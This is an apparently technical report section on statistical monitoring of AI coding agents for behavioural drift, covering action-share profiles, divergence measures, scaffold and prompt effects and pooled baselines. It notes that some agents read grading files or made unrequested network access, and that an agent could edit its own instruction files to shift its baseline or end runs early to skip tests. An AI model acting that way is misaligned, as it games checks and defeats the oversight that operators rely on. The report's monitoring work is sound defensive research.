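The method needs a stopping point, because a very long vocabulary would eventually contain whole trajectories. Oderinwale uses the V-measure, a score for how well clusters match a set of labels:

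V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity, h, is high when each cluster contains only items with the same label. Completeness, c, is high when all items with the same label are in one cluster. The score levelled off between 128 and 256 vocabulary entries and peaked at 0.644 with 192. Because the labels were the agents' names, this vocabulary suits telling those agents apart, but it may not be the best one for detecting drift. For example, if every model normally runs the tests, testing does little to distinguish them, but a monitor should still detect an instance that stops testing.

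Oderinwale applied the method to public records of ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. A classifier matched unseen trajectories to the right agent with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance. (That chance rate implies nine candidates, although Oderinwale lists ten agents.) Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when the training and test data shared no tasks, which is good evidence that the classifier had not just memorised how agents handle particular bugs.

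Some of the habits are easy to see. In Claude 4's trajectories, 60% of all transitions went from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4o often edited again straight after a test. The most distinctive habit was DeepSeek-R1's move from searching the code to creating a file, which occurred under the DARS scaffold at 31.6 times the comparison rate. But this made up only 2.2% of its transitions, or about one every two runs. A monitor would need many runs to detect that such a habit had disappeared.

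The accuracy figure may overstate how well the classifier recognises models, because several agents differ in both model and scaffold and it may have recognised either. DeepSeek-R1 appears only under DARS, for example, and DeepSeek-V3 only under Moatless. The Agentless scaffold prescribes a fixed 13-step procedure, which would be easy to recognise whatever model it ran. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a scaffold, were much harder to identify, with F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.30. The models are also old, with none newer than Claude 4. Lugoloobi and colleagues provide some reassurance on both points because they kept the scaffold fixed and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they studied browsing, not coding.

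### Entropy and divergence

Once an instance's activity is a set of shares, a monitor can summarise it with entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the agent's activity made up of action v. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its activity. It is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing and about 1.58 bits if it divides its activity equally among three actions.

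Suppose the baseline for a coding agent is 50% read, 30% edit and 20% test, and one instance has 50%, 45% and 5%. The baseline has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.485 bits. The instance has 1.234 bits, so its behaviour has become less varied. Entropy does not detect every change. An instance with 50% read, 20% edit and 30% test has the same entropy as the baseline, because entropy does not depend on which action has which share.

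Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares action by action. It is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

In the example, the average distribution is 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, with an entropy of 1.406 bits. The entropies of the two original distributions average 1.360 bits, so the divergence is about 0.046 bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common.

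On that scale 0.046 looks negligible, even though tests have fallen from 20% of the instance's actions to 5%. Published values do not help much in judging it, because they were calculated with a different vocabulary of actions. Oderinwale reports 0.25 between a model and another trained on its trajectories, and 0.533 between two agents that run the same model under different scaffolds. The choice of vocabulary can also hide the change completely. If the monitor counted edits and tests as one action, both distributions would be 50% and 50%, and the divergence would be zero.

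The number also depends on how much activity the monitor has recorded. Suppose the instance's profile comes from 20 actions: 10 reads, 9 edits and 1 test. If each action were an independent draw from the baseline, a normal instance would be at least this far from the baseline about 11% of the time. With 200 actions in the same proportions, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models from browser events, their average F1 score similarly rose from 0.27 after 10 events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

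Normal instances will usually vary more than this calculation predicts, because real actions are not independent draws. One read tends to lead to another, and one task may need far more tests than the next. The monitor therefore has to measure the normal spread by calculating the same divergence for many normal instances over periods of similar length. A value of 0.046 bits deserves attention if 95% of those instances stay below 0.02, but is unremarkable if half of them exceed 0.06.

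### Choosing what to measure

Operators often already track whether their agents complete tasks, but agents with similar success rates can behave very differently. In Oderinwale's study, DeepSeek-R1 under DARS fixed 47.0% of the bugs and Claude 3.7 under SWE-agent fixed 50.7%, but DeepSeek-R1 followed an edit with a test within five steps in 86% of its runs, compared with 18% for Claude 3.7. Part of that gap may come from how the study mapped events to actions. Claude 4 scored 0% on the same criterion, which is implausibly low for a capable coding agent and could mean that the mapping missed tests run through the command line.

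AgentSpy's evidence does not depend on that mapping. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model with a 100% success rate, meaning that all three runs passed every test. Two reviewers still found activity unrelated to the task in 18.2% of them, including unrequested network access and, in six cases, reading the files used for grading. In 17.0%, at least one run reached the result without the guidance supplied for the task.

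The measures differ in how stable they are when nothing important has changed, how sensitive they are to a real change, and how much private information they expose. The ratings below are judgements based on the studies above, which did not test all the measures side by side.

| Measure | Stability | Sensitivity | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Low, because instructions alter it | High for changes of model version | High |
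| Shares of actions | Moderate, because they vary with the task and scaffold | Moderate, but blind to changes in order | Low if the monitor keeps only counts |
| Transitions and recurring sequences | Moderate, but rare ones need many runs | High for changes in method | Low if the monitor keeps only counts |
| Commands, files and hosts | Moderate on repeated tasks, low across different ones | High, including for activity inside scripts | High, because names can reveal the work |
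| Timing and cost | Low, because servers and hardware may affect them | High, but the cause is often unclear | Low to moderate |
| Success rate | High on a fixed mix of tasks | Low for changes in method | Low |

For the coding agent that stops running its tests, action shares and transitions are the natural starting point because they measure the habit directly and need no record of the code or conversation. System-level records are worth adding where agents run scripts that others have written. Even metadata can reveal private information. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others, who inferred which agent application a person was using, and some of that person's attributes, from network traffic without reading its contents.

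An operator can limit the exposure by converting each trajectory to counts and deleting the original, but the counts are then tied to one vocabulary. If the operator later discovers that the mapping missed tests run through the command line, it cannot correct the old profiles and has to collect a new baseline.

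## How much scaffold, prompt and chance change the behaviour of one model

Two instances of the same model can have different profiles without any drift. They may run under different scaffolds or system prompts, one may get harder tasks, and repeated runs of the same task differ by chance. Anyone monitoring them has to know how large these ordinary differences are before treating a difference as a warning.

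### The parts of a measurement

Let y be one measurement from one run, such as the number of tokens used, or a 1 if the agent ran a test and a 0 if it did not. For model m under scaffold s on task t,

y = μ + Mₘ + Sₛ + (MS)ₘₛ + Tₜ + ε

Here μ is the average over all runs. M is the difference between the model's average and μ, and S and T are the corresponding differences for the scaffold and the task. The interaction, MS, is what remains of the difference between a model-scaffold pair's average and μ after subtracting M and S. The residual, ε, contains everything else, mainly chance.

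A monitor detects replaced weights as a change in M. S and T change when operators switch scaffolds or assign different work, so the baseline should allow for them. The residual determines how many runs the monitor needs.

The boundary between model and configuration is partly a convention. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Under that convention, lowering the effort setting counts as changing the model.

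If the interaction between model and scaffold is large, a single correction per scaffold will not work, and the monitor needs an expected value for each pair of model and scaffold. Suppose the invented fleet, whose model ends 10% of runs with a test under scaffold A and 50% under B, gains a second model that does so in 40% of runs under either. The average is then 25% under A, 45% under B and 35% overall, so a fixed correction adds 10 points to every instance under A and subtracts 10 from every instance under B. The original model's corrected rates are 20% and 40%, so half the gap remains. The correction also creates a gap for the second model, whose rates become 50% under A and 30% under B.

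### Three coding scaffolds on 642 tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured these terms for coding agents. It ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds, with one counted attempt at each of 642 tasks from real software projects. The mini-swe-agent scaffold offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

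| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in success, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% includes both chance and the effect of some tasks suiting a particular model or scaffold. These two effects cannot be separated because each combination was attempted only once.

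The scaffold's share is tiny partly because it is a share of the variance in single pass-or-fail results, which vary widely. A monitor usually compares averages over many runs. Every combination in this study attempted the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel in the averages. The model accounts for about 80% of the variance among the nine averages in the table, the scaffold for about 9%, and the interaction between them for about 11%.

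The Pi column shows that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Pi lowered success by about 2 points on average compared with mini-swe-agent. Correcting for that average would roughly fit Kimi K3, but Inkling lost nearly 6 points and GLM-5.3 gained about 1 (a gain that could be chance).

The interaction between model and scaffold is far larger for token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million under every scaffold. A monitor whose baseline for Pi was half the mini-swe-agent figure for every model would flag every healthy GLM-5.3 instance running under Pi.

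An agent can also get similar total scores under two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Inkling's scores under mini-swe-agent and OpenCode differ by only 1.7 points, yet it solved 23 tasks only under mini-swe-agent and 34 others only under OpenCode. Chance explains some of this difference. But Hardy and colleagues analysed nine other benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

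### Why other studies find larger gaps

Several other studies found that the scaffold changes success by ten points or more.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a set of software bugs under SWE-Agent, a scaffold for coding, and 34% under a general-purpose scaffold. The paper also reports its own test of three models under three scaffolds, with two runs of each task. Scores differed by 8.5 to 13 points between scaffolds for the same model, and by 2.5 to 5 points between models under the same scaffold.

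*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require web research, reading files and running code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) included a small test on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

| Benchmark | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 642 | 7.5 points |
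| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 3 × 3 | 100 | 13 points |
| GAIA, Level 2 | 5 × 3 | 86 | 28 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (leaderboard) | 3 × 2 | 50 | nearly 48 points |
| τ-bench | 3 × 4 | 15 | 27 points |

The main problem with the τ-bench figure is its small sample. The 27-point gap is a difference of four tasks out of 15, with each task attempted once. If every task had a 50% chance of success, two sets of 15 attempts would differ by at least four successes about 20% of the time, and this gap was the largest of 18 such comparisons. The paper reports that the differences are not statistically significant. Chance could not plausibly explain the leaderboard gaps, even though they are based on only 50 tasks.

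The effect of the scaffold also depends on the tasks. Two of the three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 solved about 97% of the tasks, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. On GAIA, the gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 was 3 points on the easier Level 1 questions and 28 points on Level 2 (56% to 84%). These figures exclude runs that failed because of a fault in the provider's software. If those runs count as failures, the gaps are 13 and 14 points, so the difference between levels depends heavily on whether they are included.

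The scaffolds in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were also relatively similar, since all three are general coding tools with a command line. The 100-task study deliberately compared a bare scaffold, with no retries or checks, to one that checks each step and can return to an earlier state. In Starace's study, the ReAct scaffold, which alternates between reasoning and acting, had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool, so part of the gap between ReAct and the others comes from the tools.

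The choice of models also affects the comparison. The 100-task study chose three models with similar coding scores, which almost guaranteed that the model's effect would be small. SWE-Bench Pro V2 included Inkling, which clearly trailed the other two models, and this increases the model's share. The 100-task study also reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one run in 200.

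Starace preregistered the prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. After excluding the provider's fault, he found that the gap shrank from the weakest to the strongest Anthropic model on Level 1, but the strongest model had the largest gap on Level 2. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model upgrade will eliminate scaffold effects.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) is a useful check because it tested more scaffolds. It ran five models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and analysed scores averaged over tasks. The model explained 58% of the variance, the scaffold 12%, their interaction 12% and run-to-run differences 18%. Without the run-to-run share, the split is roughly 71%, 15% and 15%, which is much closer to the 80%, 9% and 11% for SWE-Bench Pro V2 than the published shares suggest. The shares vary widely between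 kinds of work. For questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together reached 40%.

### Whether a model keeps its rank when the scaffold changes

Hardy and colleagues summarise the interaction in one number, which they call inter-scaffold reliability. It measures how well model rankings under one scaffold agree with those under another. With many tasks, it approaches

ρ = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(MS))

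where σ² is the variance of each term. A scaffold that makes every model worse by the same amount does not reduce ρ, because the ranking stays the same. This is one reason why the measure can disagree with a study of average gaps.

Their estimates for the nine benchmarks range from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. By the formula, the low value means the interaction varies 5.6 times as much as the model effect, and the high value means about a sixth as much. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives roughly 0.8 to 0.9, although Hardy and colleagues use log-odds of success rather than percentages.

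Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals do not overlap, so at least these two benchmarks probably differ.

The same analysis supports defining a monitor's types as a model in a given scaffold. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models regardless of scaffold. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.10. Similarly, more data from an instance under scaffold A will make the baseline for A more precise, but it will not show how the model behaves under scaffold B.

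### The path to the result

Most of this evidence concerns whether an agent succeeds, but the profiles from the previous section mainly describe how it works, which the scaffold can affect much more. On GAIA Level 2, the five models averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt under ReAct, 8.8 under a scaffold that gives planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles, and 6.4 under one that writes a complete plan before acting. ReAct's browser may account for some of the difference, but the other two scaffolds had identical tools and their averages still differed by 27%.

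In this case, every model made fewer calls under the plan-first scaffold than under ReAct. A correction for scaffold would therefore have the right sign for each model, even if its size were wrong.

Some habits depend more on the model. Dan and colleagues found that Inkling spent 42 to 51% of its time reading and searching across scaffolds. They conclude that the model determines how the time is spent. Their figures for GLM-5.3 suggest a weaker conclusion, since testing, building and checking code took 30 to 58% of its time, depending on the scaffold. A baseline wide enough to include both values could miss an instance that had almost halved its time on these tasks.

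Such a change would matter because, among runs with the same scaffold, programming language and length, those in which the agent ran a test after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This is a correlation, and an agent may be more likely to reach a final test when its work is going well.

Task difficulty also affects how much a model writes. In its median failed run, a model wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as in its median successful run with the same scaffold. An instance that gets harder bugs can therefore cost more to run without having drifted.

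*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,500 trajectories from five combinations of model and scaffold, including pairs that share a model and pairs that share a scaffold. Its software sorts the actions in each trajectory into nine types, then aligns two attempts at the same task to find where they diverge. The study found that successful runs differed in how soon the agent reached the relevant code and how much failed work it did, and that the agent's path changed with both the scaffold and the model.

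In one example, Opus 4.6 under Claude Code fixed a bug in 10 steps without a failed action. GLM-5 under OpenCode took 49 steps to fix the same bug, with repeated failures. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so either or both could have caused the extra steps.

The study is also useful for deciding what to record. Failed and successful runs differed little in which files the agents opened, but more in which functions they chose to change. Repeated searching was the most stable sign of a difficult task, so operators who see more of it should check whether the tasks have become harder before suspecting the agent.

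### Traces that the scaffold leaves by itself

Some differences in a profile come from how the scaffold works and are weak evidence about the model's choices. For example, Claude Code may log one model response as several entries, while OpenCode keeps the same information together, so a count of raw log entries would differ even if the two agents behaved identically. Under mini-swe-agent, agents edit files through shell commands, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier therefore misses some edits to test files.

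Time limits also affect behaviour. Under mini-swe-agent's 30-second limit, agents ran long jobs in the background and spent part of their time waiting for them. In the medical study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations under the ZeroClaw scaffold, but usually produced an answer under Codex and Claude Code. More generally, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds, but on questions that every scaffold answered, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall in success may therefore mean that the scaffold has begun to cut runs short.

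Retries can come from the way a scaffold presents its tools. Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function, so the model had to find each tool and then call it through a special command. The models often tried to call the tool directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same success rate. If a routine scaffold update added such a search function, the instance's errors and token use would jump even though its model had not changed.

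Scaffolds can also cause failures that appear only in some tasks. The Pi and OpenCode scaffolds gave agents a version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the one used for grading. In 13 runs, an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version and the grading program crashed.

A scaffold can hide a change of model. *The Double Measurement Confound* describes a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. Seven models submitted byte-identical data under it. When the researchers left those decisions to the models, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. A monitor of the original system could not detect a replaced model from the submissions, so it would have to record the requests and replies between the scaffold and the model.

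### System prompts

The scaffold comparisons do not show how much of the effect comes from prompts, because each scaffold uses its own prompts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case in which success on command-line tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model. The developers changed the prompt, the software around the tools and the checks on the output at the same time, so the prompt's share of the 13.7-point gain is unknown.

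The 3% drop linked to Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's messages, described earlier, is a clearer example. Internal testing missed it, so a short instruction can have an effect too small for routine tests to detect but large enough to matter across many users.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the effect of instructions depends on the model. They removed a planning tool, along with the instructions to use it and the plan displayed at each turn. On browser tasks, the median run of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed no clear change in success there, but on clinical calculations the number of its runs that lacked the required output rose from 24 to 47 out of 96. Because the experiment changed a tool as well as the text, it is only indirect evidence about prompts.

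An operator can measure the effect of changing its prompt by running the old and new versions on the same tasks, with the model, scaffold and settings unchanged. It should repeat this for each model, because the same prompt change can affect models differently, which adds an interaction between model and prompt to the decomposition.

### Chance and the smallest visible change

Identical configurations can produce very different runs. *The Double Measurement Confound* reports 30 runs of GPT-4o, with different random seeds, on a task that required collecting records and removing duplicates. The model succeeded in 14 of them. It began by requesting page 0, which did not exist, and succeeded in exactly the runs in which it then tried another page number. The average success rate of 47% therefore does not describe a typical run, and a monitor that saw only a few runs could easily mistake a streak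 of failures for drift.

Averaging reduces this variation. If the monitor knows the normal rate p, the standard error of a rate observed over n independent runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A monitor with a 5% false positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate if the fall is about 2.5 standard errors. For an instance that normally ends 50% of its runs with a test, the smallest fall it can detect this reliably is about 28 percentage points with 20 runs, 12 with 100 and 6 with 400. Halving the detectable fall takes four times as many runs. If the monitor has to estimate the normal rate from the same number of earlier runs, the smallest detectable fall is about 1.4 times as large.

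A week of work may contain an unusual number of hard tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. Repeating the same tasks avoids this problem. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the task explained about a third of the variance in success, so a comparison on identical tasks would need roughly a third fewer runs for the same precision.

The smallest detectable change in token use depends strongly on the work. Wang and colleagues ran each set of tasks three times under their own scaffold. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on clinical calculations, average use was 230,000 tokens per run, and the standard deviation between the three averages was 10,000. By the same rule of 2.5 standard deviations, a monitor that compared one new set with this baseline could detect a rise of about 11%. With GPT-OSS-120B on longer data-processing tasks, the average was 990,000 tokens and the standard deviation 380,000, so token use would have to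 nearly double before the monitor could detect the change. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a single percentage threshold for both kinds of work would clearly be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

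## Building the baseline when one model runs in many configurations

Because the scaffold can change a model's behaviour so much, a single baseline per model fails even in simple cases. In the invented fleet, where testing rates are 10% under scaffold A and 50% under B, an instance under A that rises to 30% matches the fleet average. But the standard deviation of a 10% rate over 36 runs is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 36) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the instance is four standard deviations above the usual rate for scaffold A. A normal instance under A would end 11 or more runs with a test in only about one in 1,800 samples of 36 runs.

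The pooled baseline also causes false alarms. If the monitor allows only for chance variation, a band of two standard deviations around 30% runs from about 15% to 45%, and most healthy instances fall outside it. Allowing for the fleet's real spread widens the band to between 0 and about 72%, but then an instance under A could test six times as often as usual without raising an alarm.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes the same problem in software that classifies images around the clock. Pictures taken at night differ from a reference set that includes daytime pictures, so a simple monitor raises alarms all night. Operators often make the monitor less sensitive, and it then misses changes that matter. The paper's method instead compares P(s | c), the distribution of a measurement s in a given context c, and doesn't count a change in the mix of contexts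 as drift. For a coding agent, s could be whether a run ended with a test, and c could be the scaffold, the prompt version and the kind of task. P(s | c) is hard to estimate when many contexts have little data.

### Separate baselines

The simplest method gives each configuration its own baseline. The monitor takes n reference runs from one configuration, counts the k runs that ended with a test, and uses k/n as the expected rate. This method makes no assumption about how scaffolds and prompts combine, so it can handle a scaffold that suits one model but not another. It works well for scaffolds A and B, which have 500 instances each.

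Building a separate baseline for each configuration fails when there are many configurations. If a fleet runs two scaffolds, each with 25 prompt versions, it has 50 configurations, and dividing the work into four kinds of task makes 200 groups. Some of these groups will have only a handful of runs. If two out of four runs ended with a test, the estimated rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 93%.

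Statisticians comparing hospitals have dealt with this problem of small samples for decades. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) advised the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, on how to judge hospitals by their patients' deaths. Among 4,171 hospitals, the median had 15 Medicare heart-attack patients in 2006, and a quarter had fewer than five. A hospital with two such patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%.

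### Regression on the configuration and the work

Regression uses the whole fleet's runs to estimate the effect of each scaffold, prompt version and kind of task. A common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + a(scaffold) + b(prompt version) + c(kind of task)

p is the probability that a run ends with a test, μ is a starting value, and a, b and c are the estimated effects. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. For example, a prompt version that doubles the odds of a test raises the rate from 10% to 18% under scaffold A and from 50% to 67% under scaffold B. The fleet with 200 groups now requires estimating only about 30 effects, and each run helps estimate three of them.

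The output is an expected probability for every run. The monitor adds these up for each instance and compares the total with the number of tests it observed. Ash and colleagues describe the same calculation for hospitals:

ratio = observed deaths / expected deaths

The expected number of deaths comes from a national model of how patients' condition on admission affects their risk. A hospital that takes mostly low-risk patients may have a death rate of 6%, and a referral hospital for very sick patients a rate of 16%. If the model predicts those rates for their patients, both hospitals have a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.0.

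The ratio distinguishes the two instances from the earlier example, whose testing rates under scaffold B both fell to 20%. A normal instance under that scaffold tests 60% of its code changes and 10% of its documentation edits. The first instance handled 20 code changes and 80 documentation edits in 100 runs, so its expected number of tests is 20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1 = 20, and its ratio is 20/20 = 1.0. The second handled 80 code changes and 20 documentation edits, so its expected number is 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 50, and its ratio is 20/50 = 0.4.

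Adjustment can change most of a comparison's verdicts. *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates* found 20 hospitals with unusually high fall rates before adjustment and, after adjustment, classified 18 of those findings as wrong. *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance* studied deaths within 30 days of a hip fracture in the Netherlands. Nine hospitals had unusually high death rates before adjustment and eight did afterwards, but five of the eight were not among the original nine. Adjusted verdicts can also be wrong. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* warns against the "case-mix adjustment fallacy", the assumption that any difference remaining after adjustment reflects the quality of care. Likewise, an instance with a ratio of 0.4 may have drifted, or its tasks may differ in a way the regression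 left out.

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested a similar formula on coding agents. They set the log-odds of success equal to the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty. They then withheld the results for some pairs of model and scaffold, where the model and the scaffold each appeared in other pairs, and predicted which tasks those agents would solve. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions had an AUC of 0.930, meaning that a randomly chosen success had a 93% chance of having received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Predicting from each task's average success rate alone gave 0.852, and a model fitted to all the data, including the withheld results, reached 0.949.

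These results are encouraging because the formula has no interaction term between model and scaffold. But AUC is a lenient test for a monitor, since it depends only on the order of the predictions. If the formula overestimated one agent's success by ten points on every task, the order of that agent's tasks would not change, but its baseline would be ten points too high. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding model and scaffold abilities together may become less accurate as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

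Regression also needs configurations that overlap, such as the same model running under more than one scaffold. In the public results that Hardy and colleagues analysed, 13 models attempted a set of competitive programming problems under two scaffolds, but in only 14 combinations, so only one model ran under both. A comparison of the scaffolds on those problems alone therefore depends heavily on that model. If no model had run under both, the data could not separate the scaffolds' effects from the models'. Statistical assumptions would still produce an estimate, but Hardy and colleagues point out that assumptions cannot replace the missing evidence. An operator can avoid the problem by running a few instances of each model under more than one scaffold.

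The same caution applies to kinds of work. If an instance starts receiving database migrations and the reference data contain none, the monitor should report that it has no baseline for them instead of using the expected rate for ordinary code changes.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a separate baseline and a shared one. It moves each configuration's estimate towards the type's average, and moves it further when the configuration has less data. The estimate is

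estimate = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (type's average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between configurations' true rates, σ² is the variance between runs within a configuration, and n is the number of runs in the configuration. The weight w is close to 1 when the configuration has many runs, or when configurations differ so much that the type's average is a poor estimate of any one configuration's rate.

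In the invented fleet, the average rate is 0.30. Each scaffold's rate is 0.20 from that average, so τ² is 0.04. The run variance is 0.09 under A and 0.25 under B. A shared value of 0.16 is close to their average and keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the company introduces a new scaffold, and two of its first four runs end with a test. Then σ²/n = 0.16/4 = 0.04, so w = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40. After 36 runs, 18 of them with a test, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48. The observed rate is 50% in both cases, but the monitor gives it more weight after 36 runs.

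The estimate still has a variance of (1 − w)τ², which the alarm band must include. If the monitor will judge an instance on its next m runs, the total variance is

(1 − w)τ² + σ²/m

The first term is uncertainty about the baseline, and the second is chance variation in the new runs. The table gives bands of two standard deviations for the next 36 runs.

| Earlier runs | Runs with a test | Weight on own rate | Estimate | Alarm band |
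|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 30% | 0–72% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 9–71% |
| 36 | 18 | 0.9 | 48% | 30–66% |
| 396 | 198 | 0.99 | 50% | 36–64% |

With only four earlier runs, the band is so wide that an instance's testing rate could fall to 10% without triggering an alarm. With 36, the same fall would be far outside the band. Adding more baseline runs beyond that helps little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the new runs. Real bands around 50% would be somewhat wider because the run variance there is 0.25 rather than 0.16.

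The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent samples. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the sampling of tasks from repeated attempts at each task. Suppose the run variance of 0.16 includes 0.05 from differences between tasks. If the 36 runs are three attempts at each of 12 tasks, the variance of their average is 0.05/12 + 0.11/36 = 0.0072, compared with 0.0044 for one attempt at each of 36 tasks. The weight then falls from 0.90 to about 0.85, and a monitor that ignores the repetition will set its band too narrow.

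A more serious problem is choosing which average to move a new scaffold's estimate towards. No scaffold in the invented fleet has a testing rate of 30%, so moving the estimate towards 30% makes sense only if nobody knows which existing scaffold the new one resembles. If the new scaffold is a revision of B, its estimate should move towards 50%.

Medicare's model for comparing hospitals went wrong by moving estimates for small hospitals towards the national average, although previous research had found that death rates tend to be higher at hospitals that treat few patients. The model therefore reported near-average risk at small hospitals, which *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) calls a mistake caused by poor calibration. In an analysis of 377,615 heart-attack patients at 4,289 hospitals, described in Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and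 Hospitals*, the error was worst for the smallest hospitals.

Ash and colleagues recommend that Medicare seriously consider moving each estimate towards the average for similar hospitals, but they are cautious about defining similarity by the number of patients. A hospital may have few patients because it performed badly, so that number could be a result of the quality being measured. They are more comfortable with the number of beds, which performance affects less. By the same reasoning, a monitor can group coding agents by scaffold and assigned work, but should be wary of grouping them by how many tasks they complete.

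The monitor should use partial pooling to estimate an instance's expected rate, then compare that with the instance's unadjusted recent rate. Pooling the recent rate as well would move it towards the average and shrink the departure that the monitor is meant to detect. Measured in standard deviations, the departure is multiplied by √w, where w is the weight given to the instance's own rate, so with a weight of 0.5, a departure of 4 becomes 2.8. Ash and colleagues cite a similar result from unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch, in which hospital estimates without pooling were less accurate on average but substantially better at detecting exceptional hospitals.

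### Adjusting away the fault

Each variable added to the baseline makes some behaviour count as expected. Ash and colleagues give the example of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Patients who develop it in hospital are much more likely to die, so including it would improve predictions of deaths. But poor care may have caused the shock, and a hospital that let patients deteriorate would then get credit for treating very sick patients. The expected number of deaths should therefore depend only on patients' condition when they arrived.

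An agent's baseline should depend only on the task as it arrived. Suppose an instance starts ending its runs early and so skips the tests. If the baseline adjusts for run length, it will predict few tests for such short runs, and the ratio of observed to expected tests will stay near 1.0.

Only prompt versions that an operator has approved should enter the baseline. Some agents can edit their own instruction files, and if every edited file counts as a new version with a new baseline, an agent can change the standard it is measured against. US courts apply a similar rule in employment discrimination cases. Expert witnesses who estimate the effect of sex or race on pay usually have to leave out job title and rank, because the employer decides those and may have discriminated in deciding them.

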